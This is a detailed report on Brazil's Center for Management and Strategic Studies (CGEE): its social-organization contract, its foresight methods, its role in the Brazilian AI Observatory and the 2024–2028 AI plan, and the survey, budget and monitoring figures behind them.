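# CGEE, its studies of artificial intelligence and the Brazilian AI Observatory

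## What CGEE is and how it works, from 2001

The Center for Management and Strategic Studies (Centro de Gestão e Estudos Estratégicos, CGEE) is a private non-profit association in Brasília that studies the future of science and technology for the Brazilian government. Its main client is the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI), which pays it under a multi-year contract. Most of its work is foresight, the structured study of possible futures to inform present decisions. It also evaluates existing policies and helps the ministry write new ones. Some official translations call CGEE the "Center for Strategic Studies and Management".

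Two policy documents and two observatories come up throughout CGEE's work on artificial intelligence (AI). MCTI issued the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA) in April 2021. The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), titled "AI for the Good of All", covers 2024–2028. The Brazilian AI Observatory (OBIA) is a public platform of AI indicators and studies. NIC.br, the executive arm of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, coordinates it, with CGEE as a partner. CGEE also publishes data and studies on AI and other digital technologies through its own Digital Technologies Observatory (OTD).

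### Founding

CGEE grew out of a change in how Brazil financed research. In 1997 the government began setting up sectoral funds, starting with oil and gas. These were pools of research money for particular industries or purposes, each with a managing committee. The ministry now had more money to direct and more people to consult about it, including other ministries, regulators, academics and companies. In its first annual report, *Relatório 2002* (2002), CGEE wrote that the national research system was known to lack foresight and planning, as well as monitoring and evaluation, including any measure of whether a programme had worked.

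In March 2001 the ministry opened a preparatory project with the United Nations Development Programme, partly to decide what legal form the new work should take. It chose a private body under contract, although a department inside the ministry could have done both jobs. CGEE attributed the choice to an international movement towards management by results, with fewer layers of hierarchy and more partnerships outside the state. Under this arrangement, which the report calls "controlled freedom", the body would have autonomy and flexibility and could bring more outsiders into the planning.

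On 20 September 2001, during the National Conference on Science, Technology and Innovation, 273 people from 22 states and about 100 institutions signed CGEE's founding record. They elected Evando Mirra de Paula e Silva and Marcio de Miranda Santos as the first directors. The explanation of the ministry's motives comes only from CGEE, in a report to its founding members and the public after its first year, which its board called promising.

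### The social organization model and the third contract

In Brazilian law CGEE is a "social organization", a private non-profit that the state has qualified to carry out public work under contract. Law No. 9.637 of 15 May 1998 created the category, for fields that include scientific research, health, culture and the environment. An association is first set up as a private body with its own statute, and the president then qualifies it by decree. Decree No. 4.078 of 9 January 2002 qualified CGEE. Qualification makes an association eligible to sign a management contract with a supervising ministry, but provides no money itself. The contract sets out the tasks, performance indicators and payments. CGEE and the science ministry signed their first contract on 16 April 2002. *Decreto No 9.190*, the 2017 decree that regulates the law, requires the whole social organization programme to follow the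 public policy it serves, emphasise results within agreed deadlines, and stay open to public scrutiny.

The third and current contract, MCTI's *Contrato de Gestão* (2022), was signed that December and is valid until 31 May 2030. It puts the total at an estimated R$168.0 million, with R$138.0 million from MCTI and R$30.0 million from the education ministry. The proposed payments rise from R$16.8 million in 2022 to R$21.2 million in 2030. Studies, analyses and evaluations account for 15 percent of the total, and technical support to the management of the national research system for another 15 percent. Networking and the dissemination of information get 5 percent each. The remaining 60 percent, R$100.8 million, goes to "institutional development", which officially covers staff training, methods and tools, though its size suggests that it also covers most of the payroll and the rent.

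These figures are planned amounts. Congress votes the budget each year, and the ministry and CGEE then sign amendments that release money and define the work. MCTI's *Termo Aditivo 14º* (2025) provided for R$10.85 million in 2025, divided by project. The first item listed was R$300,000 for a workshop on science diplomacy. Amendments also add new tasks. The fifth, for instance, covered CGEE's work on the PBIA publication.

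The contract contains no figure for the share of CGEE's total income that it provides. CGEE may also sell services to other public bodies if the work fits its mission, and other government bodies may transfer money to it for their own projects.

MCTI measures performance with six indicators, whose weights add up to ten.

| Indicator | Weight | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, as the commissioning ministries see it | 2 | Average rating on a scale of 1 to 5; full marks from 4 upwards |
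| Quality, as users of services and observatories see it | 2 | Survey of a sample of users, on the same criteria |
| Completion of the action plan | 3 | Products finished by 31 December, divided by all products in the plan minus cancellations |
| Late delivery | 1 | Share of products late through CGEE's own fault; full marks up to 10% |
| Cost of specialist work | 1 | Average hourly pay; full marks between 0.9 and 1.3 times the market rate, otherwise zero |
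| Running costs | 1 | Full marks if no higher than the average of the previous five years, after inflation |

Each result is graded from 0 to 10, and the weighted average of the grades determines the verdict. An average of 9.4 or higher earns the highest verdict, that CGEE "fully achieved" the expected performance. CGEE can receive this verdict without earning a 10 on every result. For example, if it completes only 85 percent of the year's products, for reasons outside its control, and earns full marks on everything else, completion gets a grade of 8. The weighted sum is then 3 × 8 + 7 × 10 = 94, and the average is 9.4.

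The two ministries choose an evaluation commission of outside specialists, which normally meets twice a year to compare results with targets. CGEE's board must approve the annual report and accounts with the help of an external auditor, which CGEE must replace at least every five years. Once MCTI has adopted the commission's recommendations, it may end the contract if CGEE ignores them without good reason.

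### Board and leadership

The 1998 law reserves 20 to 40 percent of a social organization's board for public authorities and 20 to 30 percent for civil society bodies. On CGEE's board, the state's seats have gone to MCTI, the education ministry and the two federal research funders, Finep and CNPq. The Brazilian Academy of Sciences, the Brazilian Society for the Advancement of Science and the national confederations of industry and agriculture have held the civil society seats.

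Fernando Cosme Rizzo Assunção was CGEE's president when he signed the third contract in 2022, and still held the post when the English edition of MCTI and CGEE's *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025) came out. That edition lists Anderson Stevens Leonidas Gomes and Caetano Christophe Rosado Penna as directors, and Geraldo Nunes Sobrinho as director of administration and finance. Penna, whose field is strategic studies in science, technology and innovation, was a director when he spoke for CGEE at a Senate hearing on AI policy on 22 October 2025.

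### What the model allows, and the case against it

In practice, this frees CGEE from civil service procedure. It hires under ordinary labour law, by its own selection rules, and pays market salaries up to the ceiling for public servants. It can add to those salaries from its own earnings. It also buys goods and services under its own regulations, which makes it easier to bring in an outside expert for a few months. The ministry may not propose whom CGEE hires or dismisses. Civil servants can join on secondment, and in 2022 five had done so, three from CNPq and two from the national space research institute, INPE. CGEE can also keep a reserve of up to eight months' running costs, which is sensible because its income depends on the federal budget.

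The Workers' Party and the Democratic Labour Party brought a constitutional challenge over this freedom almost as soon as Congress had passed the law. They argued that the law let the state hand off its own duties and escape the rules on public tenders and competitive hiring. In 2015 the Supreme Court decided the case, ADI 1923, upholding the model but reading conditions into the law. Governments must choose social organizations through public, objective and impersonal procedures, and the organizations must hire and spend public money by the same principles, though without following the full tender rules. The court also ruled out any reading of the law that would limit the Federal Court of Accounts or the public prosecutors in checking how an organization uses public funds.

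CGEE's third contract requires it to publish its accounts, evaluation reports and purchasing rules, and to open its records to auditors and prosecutors on request. The evaluation commission normally has no duty to examine whether individual expenses and purchases were proper. That job falls to others, including the ministry. After the ministry inspected a project on planning for large metropolitan regions, it and CGEE agreed in MCTI's *Termo Aditivo 11º* (2025) to deduct R$623,097.13 from CGEE's 2025 budget. The 2022 contract capped staff costs at 50 percent of contract funds, but under MCTI's *Termo Aditivo 12º* (2025) the cap is 70 percent.

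CGEE's dependence on a single client is the harder problem, and the court's ruling does little to address it. MCTI provides most of the contract money, has a seat on the board and helps choose the evaluators. Its own units grade the studies they commissioned. CGEE must follow the ministry's policies and planning, and put the ministry's logo on everything it publishes under the contract. The contract also specifies hashtags, including #GOVERNODOBRASIL.

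CGEE does have some protection from the ministry. It has contractual autonomy in how it does its work, and in most cases a decision by MCTI to leave takes effect only after twelve months. The scientific societies on its board do not answer to the minister. But these safeguards protect the organization more than they protect unwelcome findings. When CGEE assesses a ministry policy, or one it helped the ministry write, the study can be good, but it is best read as informed work from inside the system rather than as an outside audit.

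### How CGEE does foresight

A foresight project starts with a question that the client and CGEE can both accept. Under the management contract, they write it into an amendment with a short project description, a list of products and a deadline, which for the twelfth amendment was 19 December 2025. The framing of the question shapes the study, so asking which minerals industry will need leads to a different study from asking where a fund should spend its money, even if the same geologists answer both.

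CGEE then scans for changes in the technology and in the markets and policies around it. Part of this is bibliometrics, in which analysts collect the papers on a subject, count them by year, country and institution, and link those that share authors, keywords or references. Clusters in the resulting map show who works on what, and which groups work together. Analysts can map inventions in a similar way from patent records, with companies and technical classes in place of universities and research fields. Papers and patents appear some time after the work behind them, and they leave out whatever people keep secret or never write up. Under the 2022 contract, CGEE is to build or buy tools that search, process and display large volumes of such data, so that a network of specialists can interpret it.

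CGEE also relies on specialists for what the counts cannot show. In its first report, it listed expert panels, groups convened to reach a judgement, consultations across networks, and the analysis of trends and scenarios. A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future. Analysts usually write several, varying the factors they are least sure of, and ask which decisions would still be sound in all of them. A roadmap starts from a goal and works back to the steps and dates needed to reach it. A client would choose scenarios to prepare for uncertainty and a roadmap to organize work it has already decided on.

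Once CGEE delivers the product, the ministry unit that asked for it grades the solidity of the research, the writing, the contribution, and how well the work met its aims and deadlines. For continuing services such as observatories, CGEE may suggest which users to survey, but MCTI decides. Under the 2022 contract, CGEE is to consolidate observatories on subjects such as space technology, energy, health and the bioeconomy. AI and digital technologies are not among the contract's examples.

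CGEE used a simple version of the process in its early work for the mineral fund, one of the sectoral funds, to help decide where research money for mining should go. In October 2001 Elpídio Reis surveyed the state of Brazil's industrial minerals and the technology they lacked, while the fund's technical secretariat drew up strategic guidelines. In February 2002 Arthur Pinto Chaves evaluated the projects the fund was already paying for, and Umberto G. Cordani reviewed the guidelines. None of the four documents' titles mentions scenarios or bibliometric mapping, and the exercise looks more like expert advice than full foresight.

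CGEE's board wrote that the technical secretariats of the various funds had together given the ministry the material to propose guidelines and funding actions to the managing committees. The board was describing its own organization's work, and its statement doesn't cover what the mineral committee later financed.

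## The 2021 AI strategy and the Brazilian AI Observatory, 2021 to 2026

OBIA came out of the EBIA, which MCTI issued by ordinance on 6 April 2021 and amended on 13 July. In the amended text, the ministry called for constant monitoring, evaluation and adjustment of the strategy because it expected AI to develop ever faster (Diário Oficial da União, 2021). The EBIA has nine axes, three that apply to all uses of AI and six that each concern one field. Brandão (2024), in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence centers in Brazil*, counted 73 actions under them.

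| Axis | Type | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation, regulation and ethical use | Cross-cutting | 12 |
| AI governance | Cross-cutting | 15 |
| International aspects | Cross-cutting | 4 |
| Qualifications for a digital future | Vertical | 9 |
| Workforce and training | Vertical | 6 |
| Research, development, innovation and entrepreneurship | Vertical | 7 |
| Application in productive sectors | Vertical | 4 |
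| Application in the public sector | Vertical | 10 |
| Public safety | Vertical | 6 |

A governance committee with nine thematic subcommittees was responsible for carrying out the strategy, and over time it narrowed the list of actions. On the research axis, it regrouped seven actions into three priorities, all of which relied to some degree on new AI research centres. The governance axis changed most. Only one of its 15 actions became a priority: creating a Brazilian AI observatory that could connect with observatories abroad. Under the heading of governance, the government had therefore committed itself to measuring AI, which can inform rules about how people use the technology but doesn't establish them.

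### Building the observatory

Índice Latam's *OBIA, the Brazilian AI Observatory* dates the project's start to 2022, with MCTI as its sponsor and NIC.br in the lead. NIC.br was an obvious choice because its survey centre, Cetic.br, had been measuring Brazilians' use of digital technology since 2005 and already asked some of the necessary questions about AI.

At a meeting on the strategy on 24 May 2023, the project's team presented its plan. The slides by OBIA list four implementing partners: NIC.br, the Center for Artificial Intelligence at the University of São Paulo (C4AI), CGEE, and Fundação Seade, the São Paulo state statistics foundation. MCTI appears as the ministry to which CGEE is linked. The team had organized the work around three questions:

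- What should the observatory monitor, and how?
- How should it build and classify collections of reference documents and statistics?
- How should it set up networks of cooperation and keep them going?

The team answered the first question by proposing to follow research and patents, AI skills, the labour market and startups, and the adoption of AI in industry. It also planned to monitor public policy and regulation, international agendas, and trends in technology and markets. At that point it had a pilot website, was preparing a visual identity and was awaiting a first set of indicators from Cetic.br.

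In an interview published with Brandão's article, OBIA's manager, Luiz Alexandre Reali Costa, described the difficulty of serving legislators, companies and academics, who wanted different things from an observatory, and of coordinating methods among the organizations that produced the data. The team held workshops with them and used the OECD's AI portal as a model.

The website went online in March 2024. The public launch followed on 4 September 2024, at the observatory's first seminar, where the panels covered observatories in other countries, AI in health care, and AI at work. By then the PBIA had given OBIA a place in its fifth axis, on regulation and governance. A second seminar took place in São Paulo on 28 August 2025. According to NIC.br's *2nd Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Observatory Seminar* (2025), the topics included work, education, sustainable development, and AI agents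 that change how people find information on the web. The event drew 315 people in person and 922 online.

### Who runs it, and what CGEE has contributed

NIC.br coordinates OBIA and runs it as one of its own departments. NIC.br's *Relatório Anual 2025* lists Costa as manager and a staff of four. NIC.br funds its research and other public work with fees from registering .br domain names, so it doesn't depend on MCTI's budget the way CGEE does. Before the launch, the team was setting up a governance committee with members from several sectors, but NIC.br's account of OBIA's work in 2025 does not mention it.

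CGEE's contribution is less clear. It was on the list of partners in May 2023. In his interview, Costa credited the partners as a group, including CGEE, with knowledge and resources that the project needed. Índice Latam describes CGEE as supporting a core team from NIC.br and Cetic.br. None of these accounts names a dataset or study that CGEE supplied, or a CGEE employee who worked on the observatory.

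CGEE produces indicators on the progress of the PBIA, which OBIA publishes on a page its team built in 2025. This is CGEE's only specific contribution to the observatory on record. CGEE's experience in mapping papers and patents would also suit the observatory's plans to cover research, but NIC.br has not said that CGEE does this work. The OTD, which CGEE runs itself, is a separate project.

### What the platform offers

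The website has four main sections, covering information about the observatory, indicators, AI centres and publications. The indicators cover education, health, government and various economic sectors, and mostly come from existing surveys. In November 2025 the team published a new version of the indicators portal. That year it also added figures on AI theses and dissertations. OBIA and Cetic.br also supply data to the Latin American AI Index, which compares countries in the region.

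OBIA's first publication was a book on the potential, risks and prospects of AI in health care, which *On the Brazilian Observatory for Artificial Intelligence* (Meira Silva, Oliveira, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) dates to July 2024. The team formally launched the book, part of a series of sectoral studies, at the September seminar, which had a panel on AI in health care.

The document repository is more ambitious, and it is behind schedule. In *Observatório Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (OBIA)*, Costa presented it to the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee in April 2025 as a project for that year. Staff choose the documents, which include laws, bills, technical frameworks and reports by international bodies. A language model extracts the author and other details, classifies each document, and summarizes its main findings and recommendations. The system indexes the text both by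 conventional methods and as vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so a search can find relevant passages even if their wording differs from the query.

By the end of 2025 the team had selected about 1,600 documents and built a pilot. NIC.br judged the pilot a success, but wrote that the indexing, the handling of different languages and the user interface needed more work before the public could use it. It attributed the delay to gaps in capacity. The team planned to resume the project in 2026 with a revised design.

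The other project for 2025 was IAx, a hub through which AI research centres could share knowledge and resources and coordinate their events. It would connect C4AI, which the São Paulo research foundation FAPESP set up with IBM, with ten centres that FAPESP, the federal government and the Steering Committee selected in 2021 and 2023. Industry and health are the most common subjects. Brandão put public and private investment in the 11 centres at about R$240 million over ten years. The hub was still a priority for 2026, as was SINIA, a platform MCTI wants to use to map publicly funded AI research.

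NIC.br said progress was slow because a new department with a small team could not deliver everything at once. It also said the site needed new content and more regular updates to become a reference.

### The main indicators

The table shows recent figures for AI adoption in business and government. The first three rows come from Cetic.br's surveys of companies (TIC Empresas) and public bodies (TIC Governo Eletrônico), and the last two from the federal government's annual self-assessment of its information technology. The public-sector figures are as reported in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Executivo Federal* (Santos, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026), an article by officials of the management ministry, which runs the self-assessment.

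| Indicator | Source | Date | Value | Previous value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with ten or more people that use AI | TIC Empresas | 2025 | 17% | 13% (2024) |
| Federal and state public bodies that use AI | TIC Governo Eletrônico | 2023 | 30% | 24% (2021) |
| Federal public bodies that use AI | TIC Governo Eletrônico | 2023 | 49% | – |
| Federal executive agencies with an AI system in operation | Self-assessment | November 2025 | 58 of 234 | 41 (2024) |
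| AI systems in operation in those agencies | Self-assessment | November 2025 | 182 | 117 (2024) |

### From a telephone survey to an indicator

The statistic with the most influence on policy has been the share of companies using AI. The PBIA gives it as 13 percent, Cetic.br's result in both 2023 and 2024. The newest result, from NIC.br's *TIC Empresas 2025* (2026), is 17 percent, or an estimated 93,475 companies.

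The figure comes from telephone interviews of about 25 minutes, normally with the head of information technology or someone in a similar position. The AI questions belong to a module on new technologies, which is based on questions from the business survey of the European Union's statistical office. This allows comparisons between Brazil and European countries.

Cetic.br draws its sample from the national register of companies. It groups the companies by region, sector and size, and selects at random within each group. Between February 2025 and January 2026 its interviewers approached 49,331 companies and completed 4,174 interviews, a response rate of 8 percent.

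The sample deliberately overrepresents large companies, so the raw answers would give the wrong total unless Cetic.br weighted them. A company's basic weight is the number of companies in its stratum divided by the number selected from it. If a stratum has 1,200 companies and 30 are selected, each has a basic weight of 1,200/30 = 40. If only 20 of them respond, Cetic.br raises their weights to 60 so that they still represent all 1,200. Finally, it adjusts the weights so that the weighted totals match the known number of companies by region, sector and size. The share using AI is the combined weight of the companies that reported using it, divided by the combined weight of all respondents.

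Cetic.br publishes the results with margins of error, and OBIA takes the AI indicators for its portal from these results. In a simple random sample of 4,174 companies, the margin on a figure of 17 percent would be about 1.1 percentage points. The actual margin is somewhat larger because the sample is uneven, but the rise from 13 percent is probably real.

AI use varied widely by company size and sector. Half of the companies with 250 or more people used AI in 2025, compared with 15 percent of those with 10 to 49. The share was 49 percent in information and communication and 10 percent in hotels and restaurants. Of the companies using AI, 80 percent bought ready-made software or systems. The most common type was workflow automation, at 68 percent, though some respondents may have counted ordinary software in this category. The share of these companies using AI to generate language rose from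 20 to 30 percent in a year. Cetic.br's *Empresas que utilizaram tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial, por tipo de aplicação* shows that 44 percent of them applied AI to marketing or sales and 23 percent to production.

The survey excludes companies with fewer than ten people, as well as farming, mining, utilities, finance, education and health. The 17 percent therefore leaves out banks that assess loans with AI and private hospitals that read scans with it. It also counts a company that has tried one tool the same as a company that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

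The person answering the survey, such as a head of information technology, may also not know which chatbots the sales staff use on their own phones. In Cetic.br's 2025 household survey, 32 percent of internet users had used generative AI, and half of those had used it for work. The low response rate is another weakness, because weighting can correct for a shortage of small companies or of companies in the north, but not for AI users being more willing to talk about technology. So 17 percent is a reasonable measure of the trend among established companies in the sectors covered, but a poor measure of how much Brazilian business as a whole relies on AI.

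### The federal government's own use of AI

Agencies in the federal information technology system must complete the management ministry's self-assessment. Cetic.br advised on its AI questions, and the ministry shares the answers with OBIA, whose team turns them into charts on a dedicated page.

In November 2025, 234 agencies responded. Besides the 182 systems in operation, they reported 144 pilots and 341 projects that they were still exploring. Agencies most often applied AI to their core work, as the Attorney General's Office does with Super Sapiens, a system that sorts cases and helps draft legal documents. The benefit agencies expected most often was faster public services, which 181 of them cited.

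Money was the most common obstacle, reported by 187 agencies. Another 170 had trouble hiring or keeping people with the right skills, and 165 lacked adequate digital infrastructure. Yet 127 agencies reported developing AI with their own staff. The shortage extends beyond technical skills, as 105 agencies listed the legal and ethical aspects of AI among the skills they most lacked.

SGD/MGI's questionnaire, *Autodiagnóstico SISP 2025* (2025), states that the ministry will pass respondents' data to the Comptroller General and the Federal Court of Accounts. The ministry also uses the answers to allocate bonuses and to decide where its information technology analysts work. An agency could therefore gain from making its needs look urgent, and might be reluctant to tell auditors about a failed project.

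In this count, one in four agencies had an AI system in operation, while Cetic.br had found two years earlier that 49 percent of federal bodies used AI. The difference is not evidence that federal use fell, because Cetic.br's survey also covers the courts and other branches of government and measures the use of AI applications more generally.

### Risks and incidents

OBIA mainly tracks adoption and research. Its official mission includes informing the public about the risks of AI, which it has done through seminars, the health book and its collection of documents. But the 2023 monitoring plan had no category for incidents, and NIC.br described no system for recording them in its 2025 account. The indicators measure how many agencies run an AI system, but not how many people those systems have wrongly refused a benefit.

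The closest thing to a record of harm is a collection of court rulings compiled by C4AI, which follows regulation for the observatory. Its researchers search the rulings of the São Paulo Court of Justice every month for 103 AI-related terms, and by 28 June 2024 they had collected 13,064 decisions. Meira Silva and colleagues reviewed 597 of these. The term "facial biometrics" accounted for 417, and a recurring dispute was whether a loan contract was valid if the customer had signed it by face recognition. Most of the rulings upheld the contracts, though similar cases sometimes ended differently depending on the judge.

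C4AI also searches federal spending data for purchases of AI systems, which could help show where problems might arise. But its court search only finds disputes that reach one state's appeal judges, and many of the results have little to do with AI. For instance, the term "learning agent" appeared in a psychological sense. The court search is useful legal research, but it can't show how often AI fails or whether failures are becoming more common.

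NIC.br has experience running an incident service. Its computer security team, CERT.br, handled 548,734 reported security incidents in 2025 with a staff of eight, and publishes statistics on them. People and organizations report these incidents voluntarily. An AI equivalent would need different sources of reports, because the people harmed by automated decisions are often customers or benefit claimants, who may not know that AI was involved.

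## The AI plan for 2024–2028: CGEE's part in writing and monitoring it

When the president asked for the PBIA, CGEE was still revising the previous strategy, the EBIA. The government had announced the revision in 2023 to resolve the EBIA's deficiencies, according to *O Ecossistema Brasileiro de Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovação em Inteligência Artificial* (Penna, 2025), a set of slides for the Senate. Penna did not name the deficiencies, but the improvements he listed in the PBIA suggest what they were. He described the new plan as more focused and concrete, with five axes instead of nine, an explicit governance framework and a closer fit with Brazil's technological capabilities.

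How the revision ended is less clear. The rapporteur on AI policy wrote in the Senado Federal's *Avaliação de Políticas Públicas* (2025) that material from the revision went into the PBIA, but still treated the 2021 ordinance as the strategy in force. The new plan most likely absorbed CGEE's work before a revised strategy could appear.

### From the president's request to the final text

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva made the request on 7 March 2024, at a meeting of the National Council for Science and Technology (Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia), which he chairs. He wanted a proposal in time for the national science conference at the end of July. In the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), the transcript of a hearing on 22 October 2025, Luis Fernandes, then acting science minister, recalled that Lula had asked for a "tupiniquim" plan, a colloquial word for home-grown.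 Penna told the same hearing that he had come from a professorship in the Netherlands to become a director of CGEE, arriving in Brasília on the day of the council meeting. He was given the job of supporting the plan's coordination.

MCTI set up a working group through Ordinance 8.251. The ministry's executive secretariat led it, with members from the ministry's digital secretariat and the council, and a special adviser to the minister. CGEE took part alongside four other ministries, the Civil House (the office of the president's chief of staff), the National Confederation of Industry and academics.

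The work took four months. The proposal, the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), lists six workshops with 300 participants, 117 institutions represented, and more than 30 bilateral meetings with public and private bodies. It also counts 38 documents from council members, with over 300 proposals, while a later ministry presentation, Valadares's *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, counts 22 documents with 289 proposals. Neither source traces which suggestions entered the plan, so the figures are evidence of broad consultation but not of the participants' influence.

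On 23 July the science minister, Luciana Santos, took the latest version to the council. According to the minutes by the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia (2024), that version had 62 structuring actions, the plan's term for medium- and long-term measures. The proposal of 29 July had 54. Funding probably explains part of the cut, since Fernandes told senators that the Civil House had asked the group to include only actions with confirmed funding. The proposal lists a national AI centre for agriculture separately, as still without a budget source.

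Council members mostly praised the draft. The foreign ministry's representative found international cooperation hard to see in it, and the planning ministry's representative asked for realistic actions and budget details. Emmanuel Tourinho, who represented the federal universities, wanted it to cover the people whose increasingly precarious work makes AI possible. Members had two more days to comment.

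The fifth axis also changed its name, from "Regulation and Governance of AI" to "Support for the Regulatory and Governance Process of AI". Fernandes said the plan left the rules to Congress, which was already debating an AI bill, and offered technical support instead.

The government presented the proposal to Lula at the conference. In 2025 MCTI and CGEE published the final text, which kept the five axes, the 54 structuring actions and the total investment. The two annexes that describe the actions can be updated regularly.

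### CGEE's share of the work

Penna said CGEE's tasks were to organize the meetings and workshops and to contribute its own expertise. The final text credits a CGEE technical team of three: Penna as supervising director, Caroline Nascimento Pereira as project leader, and Isabela Quadros Dantas Barros. MCTI's technical team had eight people. CGEE also did the graphic design, and its management contract with the ministry covered the publication.

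MCTI and CGEE are credited as joint institutional authors, with no breakdown of who wrote what. Penna told senators that "we" had simplified the nine axes to five, which suggests that CGEE helped with the structure as well as the logistics.

He also said that CGEE had analysed the strengths and weaknesses of Brazilian AI beforehand, so that the plan could respond to them. One weakness was the loss of specialists to other countries. The proposal's corresponding measure, Action 46, set aside R$600 million to top up the pay of 1,000 AI professionals by 2026. The link is plausible, but CGEE published the study behind Penna's presentation only in March 2025, eight months after the proposal, so his statement is the only evidence that the analysis came first.

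CGEE worked on the plan more as a secretariat with research staff than as an independent author, and others made the decisions. Lula commissioned the plan, the ministry led the group that wrote it, and the Civil House set the rule on funding. The minutes of the July council meeting do not mention CGEE.

### Five axes and R$23 billion

The plan combines the structuring actions with "immediate impact actions". These are smaller projects that apply existing AI tools to a specific problem, ideally with results within a year. The table gives the planned investment for 2024–2028 and one target from each part, taken from the government's proposal and later ministry slides.

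| Part of the plan | Actions | Investment | Example of a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate impact actions | 27 or 31 | R$435.04 million | AI-assisted diagnosis in 5 pilot hospitals in the first year and 20 in the second |
| 1. Infrastructure and AI development | 13 | R$5.79 billion | A supercomputer among the five most powerful in the world |
| 2. Diffusion, training and qualification | 8 | R$1.15 billion | A national AI olympiad within 12 months |
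| 3. AI for improving public services | 19 | R$1.76 billion | AI training for 115,000 federal employees by 2026 |
| 4. AI for business innovation | 9 | R$13.79 billion | Finance for at least 500 industrial AI projects by 2028 |
| 5. Support for regulation and governance | 5 | R$103.25 million | A centre for algorithmic transparency within 120 days |
| Total | | R$23.03 billion | |

The proposal and the ministry's August 2025 slides list 31 impact actions, while Penna counted 27 that October. Some were under way before the plan existed. One of the largest is a R$92.5 million loan to Take Blip, a company that makes customer-service chatbots, for a product already in commercial use. The loan is about a fifth of the money for all impact actions. A much smaller one is the purchase of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for developers at a state bank. Listing such projects let the government point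 to quick results, but it makes the plan seem to contain more new work than it does.

More than half of the R$23 billion (R$12.72 billion) is credit, mostly from Finep and the development bank BNDES. The national science fund, FNDCT, provides R$5.57 billion in grants, and the annual federal budget provides R$2.90 billion. Private companies account for R$1.06 billion, state-owned companies for R$0.43 billion and other sources for R$0.36 billion. Fernandes said businesses had resisted disclosing their investment plans, so the private figure may be too low.

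He also told senators that the plan counted only confirmed sources. However, a note in the proposal marks the R$2.90 billion from the federal budget as a projection that each year's budget would have to confirm. The FNDCT money is more secure because Congress passed a law barring the government from freezing it. Fernandes put the fund's share at about two-thirds of the total, including loans, and said there would have been no plan without that law.

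One measure, Action 48, directs existing credit programmes towards AI in industry and makes up R$9.1 billion, or nearly 40 percent, of the total. Governance gets about 0.45 percent. That small share alone does not prove neglect, since writing guides and funding research networks costs far less than lending to factories, but it does make the plan mainly an industrial and research policy.

In the August 2025 slides, Valadares, who heads the ministry's department for digital science and technology, included a table whose parts total R$23.23 billion. He labelled it 2025–29, but the next chart shows R$23.03 billion for 2024–2028. The R$200 million difference is all in the third axis, which rises from R$1.76 billion to R$1.96 billion. He gave no reason for it, and the final text has the lower total.

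### Who oversees the plan

The proposal had three levels: a superior council to set guidelines, an executive committee to manage the plan, and thematic chambers to monitor the actions in each axis. Business, academia and civil society would have had seats on the first two. At the July meeting, two council members objected to creating another high-level body when the National Council already existed.

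The final text gives the job to CIT Digital, the interministerial committee for digital transformation, which is made up of federal government representatives and advises the president. This avoided creating a new council but removed outsiders' seats at the top of the structure, although "participatory governance" remains one of the plan's ten premises.

CIT Digital set up a working group for the PBIA by resolution in 2025. MCTI coordinates the group's 15 members, which are ministries, the presidency's Civil House and communications secretariat, and public funding bodies such as Finep, BNDES and CNPq. Neither CGEE nor NIC.br is a member. The group monitors the plan, proposes changes, and must report on progress to CIT Digital's executive committee and the National Council every year.

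CGEE supplies the tools for monitoring the plan. By October 2025, Penna had listed three: a monitoring method, a dashboard and an internal reporting form. In principle, the form collects the same information about every action, the method defines how to judge progress, and the dashboard combines the results. Penna did not give the indicators or explain who checks the answers, which matters because CGEE helped to write the plan it is measuring. Some of the plan's progress indicators are public on OBIA's website.

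### Progress and spending up to October 2025

According to Valadares, the government had delivered or started 31 percent of the actions by August 2025 and planned to launch another 48 percent by the end of the year. The 31 percent figure is hard to interpret because it combines finished projects with ones that have barely begun.

Credit moved fastest. Fernandes told senators in October that Finep had supported 596 AI projects with R$4.5 billion up to July 2025, and BNDES another 12 with R$1.2 billion. The total of R$5.7 billion is 45 percent of the credit planned for the whole period. Valadares gave the same total but attributed all of it to Finep and the FNDCT, and counted 787 projects.

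According to Fernandes's figures, Action 48 passed its target of 500 projects three years early. This may be because demand was strong, the target was low, or lenders now classify more of their ordinary innovation loans as AI, but the project count alone doesn't show which.

Grants and purchases were much smaller. Among the amounts that the two officials reported were:

- R$125 million from CNPq for 808 research projects;
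- R$52 million from Finep for four thematic AI centres;
- R$100 million from the FNDCT to integrate public databases;
- R$74.7 million awarded to 25 AI projects for government bodies, of which Finep had paid out R$40.5 million.

The supercomputer, with a budget of R$1.9 billion, was still at the purchasing stage in October. Meanwhile, the National Scientific Computing Laboratory had upgraded its existing machine, Santos Dumont, which Valadares ranked 107th in the world. The government had trained 12,000 of the 115,000 federal employees. It had exceeded the target of four new AI research institutes, selecting at least seven.

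Neither official gave a total for spending under the plan, and adding up their figures would mix loans, grants, awards and actual payments. The figures are also more than a year old, and much of the plan was due to start after the officials gave them.

The governance axis had produced a guide to generative AI for the public sector and the launch of OBIA. Its largest item is the R$40 million National Center for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI, which is to study the risks and safety of AI systems. The 120-day deadline for setting up the center would have expired in late November 2024. In August 2025 Valadares did not list the center among the axis's results or the launches he expected that year.

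### Action 52 in two versions

Action 52 aims to consolidate OBIA as Brazil's main source of information on AI. The action kept its name and purpose between 2024 and 2025, but lost its target and budget.

| | Proposal, July 2024 | Final text, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Develop and consolidate indicators and a database to follow the use and development of AI | The same, with "databases" in the plural |
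| Target | Launch OBIA within 30 days; develop indicators continuously in the main dimensions of AI | None |
| Budget | R$11.75 million from the FNDCT and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee | None |
| Expected impact | None | Better public policies, corporate strategies and decisions related to AI |

MCTI and CGEE state in the main part of the final text that each structuring action has a goal with "specific and measurable objectives with defined deadlines", but the entry for Action 52 has no such goal.

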